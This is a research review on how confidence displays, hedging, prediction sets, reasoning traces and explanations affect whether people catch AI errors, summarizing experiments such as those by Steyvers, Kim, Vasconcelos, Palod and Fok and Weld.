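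Calibrated probabilities also let people weigh how bad each possible mistake would be, a benefit that most of these experiments can't detect. If an AI reports a 20% chance of melanoma, a doctor may refer the patient even though a harmless mole is more likely, because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. An AI that answered only "harmless" wouldn't give the doctor the information to make that choice. An experimenter who counts only right answers would score such referrals as mistakes four times out of five.

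### Putting uncertainty into words

Chatbots rarely display a probability, so most users judge an answer by how it sounds. Small changes in phrasing, such as from "pretty sure" to "pretty confident," can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers introduced by each of several dozen phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's," 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's," and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's." A designer who wants to convey a probability of 70% has no obvious phrase for it.

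Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty its answers convey to readers. Across their main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models made many errors. With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated how often the answers to multiple-choice questions were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, so the explanations left out much of the information that could have warned them.

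Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. For GPT-3.5's answers, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The confident tone of a model's reasoning text may mislead readers in a similar way.

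The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." Each participant saw a mixture of these phrases, regardless of the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate phrasing, the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match that confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

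Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. People mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all versions of the explanations, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who can look things up or ask a colleague could have done more with the same warning. The experiment may also understate the value of honest phrasing, because the phrases were often unrelated to the model's confidence and participants had no reason to learn to rely on them.

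Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, let 404 people look things up while answering eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in 2023. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. For one group, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems." For another, a randomly chosen half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems."

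| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

People answered significantly more accurately when the AI hedged in the first person than when it didn't hedge. Impersonal hedging also improved accuracy, but that gain could have been due to chance. People without the AI did at least as well as any group that had it, probably because they searched for the answers. They said they had based about 93% of their answers on their own internet searches, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

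The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were right about equally often on hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges seem to have worked as a general reminder that this AI makes mistakes, much like Bo and colleagues' plain reminder to verify. They also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

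### Uncertainty for the answer, the step or the word

An answer from a language model can contain a dozen claims, some much more doubtful than others. A single confidence percentage doesn't show which claims are doubtful, so a more detailed display ought to help users find them. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this idea on 192 people with eight medical questions like Kim's, four of which the AI answered correctly and four incorrectly. Everyone read the same text, written in advance by GPT-4o-mini, and could open its links or search the web.

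One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram connecting the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty. The fourth saw words shaded in red according to their token probabilities and could use a slider to hide the shading on words below a chosen level of uncertainty.

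| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

No display reliably changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays barely changed agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

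The step-by-step diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and ran a web search on 25%, compared with 34%. They were more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram, which shows the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, as a substitute for outside evidence.

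More encouragingly, people who saw the diagram searched the web on about 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, but only 16% of those it got right. There was no significant difference among people who saw shaded words or no sign of uncertainty. The diagram may therefore have helped people search where they needed to, but they still accepted as many wrong answers as people without it. The questions were hard to settle even with a search engine. One participant who reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right.

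The experiment's rise in agreement with shaded words only just met the usual standard for statistical significance, in a paper that tests about a dozen outcomes. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The shading came from token probabilities, while the other figures came from the model's own statements, and the red words looked very different from a diagram. The researchers argue that such displays would differ in these ways in practice, but detail alone may not explain the results.

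They also deliberately left the model's overconfident uncertainty figures uncorrected. Their results therefore apply to a display that a company could build quickly from a small 2024 model. Better-calibrated figures might lead users to behave differently.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set that contains the right answer at a rate the designer chooses, such as 90%. It needs a batch of past cases with known answers. Suppose a model labels photographs, and the designer has 99 photographs with known labels:

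1. For each photograph, subtract the probability that the model gave the right label from 1. The result is high when the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For every new photograph, show all the labels whose result is 0.85 or lower, which means all those with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new photograph probabilities of 60% for "cup," 30% for "bowl" and 10% for "vase," the user sees "cup" and "bowl." If it gives "cup" 95%, the user sees only "cup." The guarantee assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99. The result for its right label is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 90 places. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets will be larger if the model is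 poor.

The guarantee holds on average over many cases. Hullman and colleagues point out that some papers wrongly describe it as applying to each individual case. Sets could contain the right label 99% of the time for easy photographs and 60% for difficult ones and still meet the 90% target overall. Unlike a list of probabilities, a set also doesn't show which of its labels is most likely.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested conformal prediction sets on 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, the emotion in Reddit comments, or the type of thing named in a sentence. One group worked without help. Another always saw the model's three most likely answers. A third saw conformal sets, which contained the right answer about as often as the sets of three but were smaller on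 average and grew when the model was uncertain. The researchers told people how often their sets would contain the right answer.

On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with no help or sets of three. On the Reddit comments, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with sets of three. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often, so the gain over sets of three must have come from the conformal sets' smaller size, from what their size showed about the model's uncertainty, or both. People gained most when the set contained a single answer. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

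The model alone was right on 67.2% of the Reddit comments and 91.1% of the names, in both cases more often than people were with its help. Only the photographs, which people already classified better than the model did, produced synergy, meaning that people with the sets did better than either one alone. Even there, the sets tended to lower people's accuracy on objects the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and buckets.

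No group in this trial saw a single answer with a percentage, so the trial doesn't show that a set is better than one. Cresswell and colleagues note that an earlier comparison between sets and single answers used images that the experimenters had picked to show cases where the single answer was wrong. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites a way of building sets that made people more accurate than standard conformal sets did. It also cites a formal analysis of the risk that people do worse if the interface forces them to choose from the set.

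Some people decide on an answer and then check whether it is in the set, while others read the set first and consider only the answers in it. The first approach keeps some of the independence that makes deciding first useful. Hullman and colleagues also describe interviews in which doctors said they would use a set to rule out a dangerous condition before giving a drug. A set suits that purpose well because the doctor cares less about the most likely diagnosis than about whether a particular one is still possible. Sets are harder to apply to a chatbot's long answer, which has no fixed list of alternatives.

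### Better judgment or less trust

The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues. The last column gives Bo and colleagues' score, which is the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim: hedges at random** | | | |
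| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.6 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.4 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 1.6 |
| **Villavicencio: level of detail** | | | |
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 1.6 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 1.4 |
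| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 1.6 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.5 |

Users who saw first-person hedges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even when an answer had no hedge. Because the hedges were placed at random, the improvement must have come from the users, who presumably checked more carefully. Impersonal hedges mostly lowered trust. People accepted about 15 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw one, but also about 12 points fewer right ones. Kim's team did not plan this comparison in advance, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

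Random hedging also looked good partly because the AI was wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, impersonal hedges on 100 answers would lead them to reject about 10 more right answers and only one or two more wrong ones. First-person hedges would lead them to reject about three more right answers for each additional wrong one. At that accuracy, hedges are worth having only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

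The shaded words raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six percentage points. The other two displays in Villavicencio's experiment showed no sign of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting tended to lower reliance on the AI instead. Neither experiment clearly shows that highlighting helps people find errors.

There is better evidence for percentages than for conformal sets that people can tell the AI's confident predictions from its doubtful ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that people follow an AI more when its stated confidence is high, though whether they then decide better depends on what they know. For conformal sets, the gain in accuracy is well established, but Cresswell's team did not report how often people rejected a set when it lacked the right answer. People chose from the set about as often as the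 stated guarantee would suggest, but they could have done so even if the sets they rejected contained the right answer.

Poelitz and colleagues found the clearest improvement in people's ability to tell an AI's right choices from its wrong ones. In their study of the puzzle task, 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and the AI chose one from a collection of 24. When participants saw only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not distinguish them from right ones. The researchers then rewrote the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely, and added a hedge only when the choice was wrong. With these messages, participants accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

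The researchers could place those hedges perfectly because they knew which choices were wrong. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty instead, people deferred to them without judging any better, and the hedges could do more harm than good. That uncertainty barely distinguished right choices from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.55. In tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the models' uncertainty rose when a person's description was vague, as it should. But when the collection contained pieces easily confused with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' uncertainty hardly changed.

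## Showing the AI's reasoning

A confidence score can indicate that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't give users anything to check. Many AI products display the reasoning behind an answer so that users can look for mistakes themselves. Researchers have found evidence that this reasoning can help users catch mistakes, but also that it can make wrong answers more convincing.

### What users see

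Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, trying approaches and correcting themselves. This reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, makes their answers more accurate, and developers introduced it for that reason rather than to inform users. An interface can display the full trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model writes afterward to justify the answer.

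According to *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries of the AI's reasoning in March 2026, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed raw traces.

A raw trace takes a lot of work to read. The 13 traces that Chen's team split into sentences averaged 156 sentences each. Experienced users in the team's survey complained that traces were long, repetitive, and hard to follow when a model reversed an earlier step. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people who read raw traces from DeepSeek's R1 model reported more mental effort and frustration than people who read summaries, explanations written afterward, or traces known to be correct.

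Summaries of a model's reasoning are shorter than the full text but can leave out a warning. One of Chen's participants examined R1's reasoning about a baseball statistic. The reasoning first gave some figures with phrases such as "but I'm not sure," and later presented them as established, although the model had found no new evidence. A summary that included only the later steps would have left out the doubt.

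### Why an unfaithful explanation can still be useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A reasoning trace, a summary of it, and an explanation written afterward can all be unfaithful. A detail in the question can change a model's answer without appearing in its trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces that were meaningless to human readers, and evidence that a correct trace is only loosely related to a correct answer. Summarizing a trace can introduce further distortion, and an explanation written after the answer can't have influenced that answer.

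Users can sometimes check an AI's answer without knowing how the AI found it. If an AI answers that 391 is not a prime number because it equals 17 × 23, anyone can multiply the two numbers. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the user verify the answer. They point out that people often solve a problem by intuition and then work out a justification. Someone else can use that justification to check the answer, even though it doesn't describe how the person found it.

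A faithful explanation can also be useless for checking a prediction. The numerical weights of a large statistical model describe exactly how it made the prediction, but no user could work through them all. Faithfulness matters more to developers debugging a model and to users who want to learn over time what it does well.

### When explanations only persuade

In early experiments, people who had an AI and its explanations made better decisions than people alone. This seemed to show that explanations helped, but in many of the experiments the AI was much more accurate than its users, who could have improved just by accepting more of its answers. Fok and Weld note that people's accuracy did not exceed the AI's own in any of these experiments.

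Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) by using an AI that was about as accurate as its users. Among other tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People working with the AI outperformed either one alone, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

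An AI can accurately show what led to its answer without making a mistake easy to spot. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme before concluding that the film was terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise as its reason. The highlights are accurate and look reassuring, but a reader has to go through the whole review to discover the mistake.

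### Checking as a cost and a benefit

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a more hopeful account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In many earlier experiments, checking the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a passage and a page of argument about it may as well answer the question alone or just accept the AI's answer. If people weigh effort against reward, such explanations shouldn't reduce overreliance.

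The researchers describe this weighing in words. A simplified version is that a person checks an answer when

chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking fixes the error × value of fixing it > effort of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right answer. If each right answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average. If each pays one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. An explanation can make checking more worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes. It saves little effort if the task was already easy or the explanation is hard to follow.

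The researchers tested these predictions in five maze studies. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 84% that people had achieved alone in a pilot. For some participants, the interface also highlighted a path to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

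The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the mazes. In small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the highlighted path as without it. In the largest, with 50 squares on each side, the path reduced overreliance, and an additional analysis found that it made people more accurate. This mostly fits the model, since solving a large maze takes far more effort than following a line through it, but the researchers had expected the path to help in medium mazes too.

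The next two studies varied the explanation. One replaced the highlighted path with a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). The list contained the same information, but people had to trace each step on the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. In the other study, the interface highlighted the rest of the path in blue after it crossed a wall, and people accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

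That result is less impressive than it sounds. Only 15 people saw the blue path, and the researchers did not set out their predictions in advance, though they had in the other studies. More importantly, software that can tell when a path crosses a wall could reject that path and look for another without human help.

In the fourth study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. They didn't learn whether their answers were correct during this part of the study, so the money alone must have changed their behavior. This makes the study cleaner evidence than Shaw and Nave's experiment that overreliance is partly a choice.

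In the last study, the researchers measured how much pay 76 participants would give up for an explanation of the AI's suggestion. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate how much they would give up. They gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more for highlighted paths than for written directions. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents. The amounts are tiny, but people valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

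Every wrong suggestion in these studies had a visible flaw, which is rarely true of a chatbot's wrong answers. The results show that people will use an explanation that makes checking much easier, but not how often an AI can provide one.

### Which answers an explanation can verify

Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation seldom lets users verify its answer. They compare solving a maze with a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. Finding a coloring may take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each connection once. Likewise, a path through a maze proves that an exit can be reached.

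A small change to the question removes this advantage. Suppose a person can reach all three exits of a maze and asks the AI which is closest. A highlighted path to one exit shows how far away it is but not whether the others are farther. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help people decide, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. Even in the original maze, a path that crosses a wall shows only that this route fails, because another route to the same exit may work.

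Fok and Weld also listed 29 combinations of a task and a type of explanation from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In three, including the two by Bansal and colleagues, they did, but they had also done so without explanations. In the other five, the explanations appeared to produce this advantage, and those were the only five that Fok and Weld classified as allowing verification. They made that classification after the results were known, and it is partly a matter of judgment, so the match is less convincing than a successful prediction would be.

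Most of the tasks without synergy involved predictions, such as who will commit another crime, what an apartment will sell for, or whether a review is fake. An explanation in these tasks usually lists the features that most influenced the AI's answer. A user might notice that a feature makes no sense, as when a system for detecting lung cancer bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. But a wrong answer can be based on plausible features. A right answer can also be based on a bad feature, and a user who spots it may reject the answer, and still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

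Even an AI that is usually wrong is worth consulting if users can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let users tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the AI's right answers and solve the rest unaided, raising their accuracy to 82% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80). If the same person couldn't verify the AI's answers, they would do better to ignore it.

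Language models now handle many tasks with checkable answers, including calculations, computer programs and statements that appear in a source. But as with cognitive forcing, a checkable answer helps only users who know enough to recognize a mistake.

### What happens when people can't check

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, which DeepSeek's R1 had answered. Each participant judged eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

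The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
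|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

A second set of results in the paper provides a check on the middle column. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers people accepted must equal 1 − (2 × accuracy − recall), where recall is the share of right answers they accepted. This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for the arguments on both sides. The two sets differ by about a percentage point, which doesn't affect the comparison.

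According to the paper's abstract, traces and explanations written afterward are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. This fairly describes the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though more so for right ones. It doesn't fit the raw trace, because people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their judgments were correct exactly as often as those of people who saw arguments on both sides, the only display that the abstract describes as improving people's ability to tell right answers from wrong.

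The researchers also claim in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. But false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the trace and 43.9% for the one-sided explanation.

Overreliance was lowest among people shown arguments on both sides. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgments. That difference could easily be due to chance, as could most of the others in the table. Two-sided explanations are worth testing on more people, but these results don't yet establish that they work.

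After each problem, participants rated whether the display had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the best ratings to the one-sided explanations, which were written by a model that had played no part in producing the answer. They rated 83% of these explanations favorably, compared with only 56.5% of the raw traces.

These ratings were also closely tied to whether people believed the answer. Participants judged the answer correct 87% of the time when they found a raw trace helpful, but only 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (67% right) than when they found it helpful (56%). A confusing trace may have been a useful sign that the model was struggling, and a developer who rewrote traces to get better ratings could remove that sign.

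### Which errors people notice

Knowing which mistakes people notice in a trace also helps in judging whether it is useful. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one case each. It consisted of a picture and a short description of a situation, followed by an AI's judgment of whether someone's behavior was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had checked the reasoning for errors, then edited some of it to leave out a necessary step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. Participants answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

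| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the judgment (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but only 39% of omissions. Even that figure overstates how well they detected omissions, because 15.5% of people reported an error when there was none. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to know that the missing step should be there. Some participants may also have reasonably considered a missing step too obvious to need stating.

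Omissions were also the most common error when Park's team examined unedited reasoning from six AI models. Summaries, which the team did not test, could make this worse because they leave out steps by design, and the reader can't tell whether a missing step was also missing from the trace.

People who missed an error planted in the AI's reasoning agreed with its judgment and trusted it almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning. Those who noticed an error gave much lower ratings. This doesn't prove that noticing errors lowered their trust, because people who already disagreed with the AI may have looked harder for errors.

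The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some of it and "definitely" and "obvious" to some of the rest. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases with the hedged wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with the confident wording. Tone had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system, so a survey of trust alone would not have detected the difference in error reporting.

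These three percentages seem to include cases where the reasoning had no planted error, because the average for the flawed reasoning alone would be about 58%. Part of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the confident tone reduced error reports most when a step was missing, so it probably also made people overlook real mistakes.

Participants had to say whether there was an error in what they had just read, which probably made them more careful. People skimming a trace in a chatbot aren't asked this and would presumably notice less. On the other hand, moral judgments are an especially hard test because they have no agreed answer that could alert a reader to bad reasoning.

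### The formats people like

If long traces are hard to read, a designer might organize them better. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic questions. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. In one part of the study, participants saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a planted error, and had to identify the faulty step or say there was none.

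| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several attempts, with their level of agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

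The plan was the most popular format, but people using it found the faulty step only 57% of the time. Plain step-by-step reasoning had the best results on both measures of error detection, and participants rated it easiest to understand and were most willing to rely on it. When the question was split into smaller problems, people found real errors almost as well but reported errors in correct reasoning more than twice as often.

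The mismatch between preference and performance is real but modest. Thirteen people preferred the plan and 11 preferred plain reasoning, which is not a clear vote against the better format. The error rates are based on very few judgments, because each participant judged each format only once in this part and saw either a correct or a faulty version. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% false alarms could be the difference between two people and five. Only two formats had planted errors in the factual questions, so the last column doesn't compare the formats on the same tasks.

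*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes an experiment with a larger gap between impression and performance. A model rewrote its reasoning as self-contained steps, each with a goal, assumptions and a result. Users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on, and correct a step they thought was wrong. The design was meant to let people check one step at a time without remembering the rest. Eighty people judged four solutions to mathematical word problems, two right and two wrong, using either this interface or an ordinary reasoning trace.

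People found the new interface significantly easier to use and more useful, but they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw the ordinary trace. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement users thought they were getting. Of the 43 people with the ordinary trace, 24 recognized at least one wrong solution, compared with 13 of the 37 with the new interface.

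Length may be the reason. Each step had to repeat the information it depended on, which made the rewritten solutions about three times as long. Each step was easier to check, but users had far more to read. Designers who want to reduce the effort of checking have to consider the whole solution, not only a single step.

### Having software look for errors first

Users would have less to read if software marked the suspicious steps. Chen and colleagues built a tool that splits a reasoning trace into sentences and identifies the earlier statements each one depends on. The tool searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. The user sees a diagram with suspected errors in red and can click one to see the evidence against it.

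On the 13 traces, the tool found an average of 80% of the errors that human annotators had found, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. When GPT-5 was simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, it found fewer of the errors (66%), but more of the steps it marked were wrong (43%), so it raised fewer false alarms. Many of the tool's false alarms occurred because it misjudged one early step and then also marked the later steps that depended on it.

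Chen's team chose to accept more false alarms because a user can dismiss a marked step after looking at the evidence, but has to read the entire trace to find an unmarked error. That is sensible if users do look at the evidence, but so many false warnings could cause alert fatigue. The 16 people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the researchers did not compare their performance with that of people reading a plain trace. Schröppel's results are a reason not to rely on such ratings.

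A second AI model can check the reasoning, but for now it is better at finding contradictions, which people often notice anyway, than at finding the omissions they tend to miss. Park and colleagues asked six models to find the same planted errors, and the models caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. When the researchers asked specifically about missing steps, the models caught 90% of the omissions but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

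Users can also check an answer against evidence instead of checking the AI's reasoning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Some saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, and everyone could open two passages of evidence with a click. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and they relied on the evidence more than on any other information, including the explanations.

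## Showing arguments on both sides, and the sources

An explanation that supports one answer usually leaves out the arguments against it and for the alternatives. Some designers instead have the AI present these arguments and let users reach their own conclusions.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for this change by comparing two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller thinks most AI decision tools resemble Bluster. On this view, cognitive forcing only delays the tool's answer.

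Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI" and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights the three most plausible of seven possible diagnoses. When the doctor picks one, such as basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), the tool shows that the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of color count against it. The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind.

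The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anesthesiologists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. Those who made the best decisions quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider, and concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

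Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. The AI's prediction was wrong for six of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction.

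The researchers calculated how strongly each fact supports a price:

weight = log [P(fact given this price) / P(fact given any other price)]

Suppose 40% of low-priced houses are more than 60 years old, compared with 10% of the rest. Being that old is then evidence for a low price, with a weight of log 4. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be −log 4, evidence against a low price.

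The table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's prediction, whether or not they had seen it. The last column is Bo and colleagues' measure of how well people told right predictions from wrong ones (higher is better).

| What people saw | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 1.1 |
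| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 1.4 |

Hiding the prediction made people agree with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing evidence on all three prices helped people tell the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, and this group took no longer than the others.

But the evidence comes from the same model as the prediction. If all three prices are equally common, the model predicts the one with the most total weight of evidence, so when it is wrong, its evidence tends to favor the wrong price too. For one house, all the evidence favored a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Le and colleagues report that all the participants chose medium, but the right answer was high.

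### Explaining the user's likely mistake

An AI can also recommend an answer and explain why it is better than the one the user probably has in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained a model on people's unaided answers to predict their most likely mistake. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, including Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates for her. The interface explained that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed only the reasons for pilates.

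Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned interface, then five more alone. After adjusting for scores on the first five questions, people who had seen the contrasts got 47% of the last five right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had the AI. The contrasts did not make people significantly less accurate while they were using the AI (56% against 58%).

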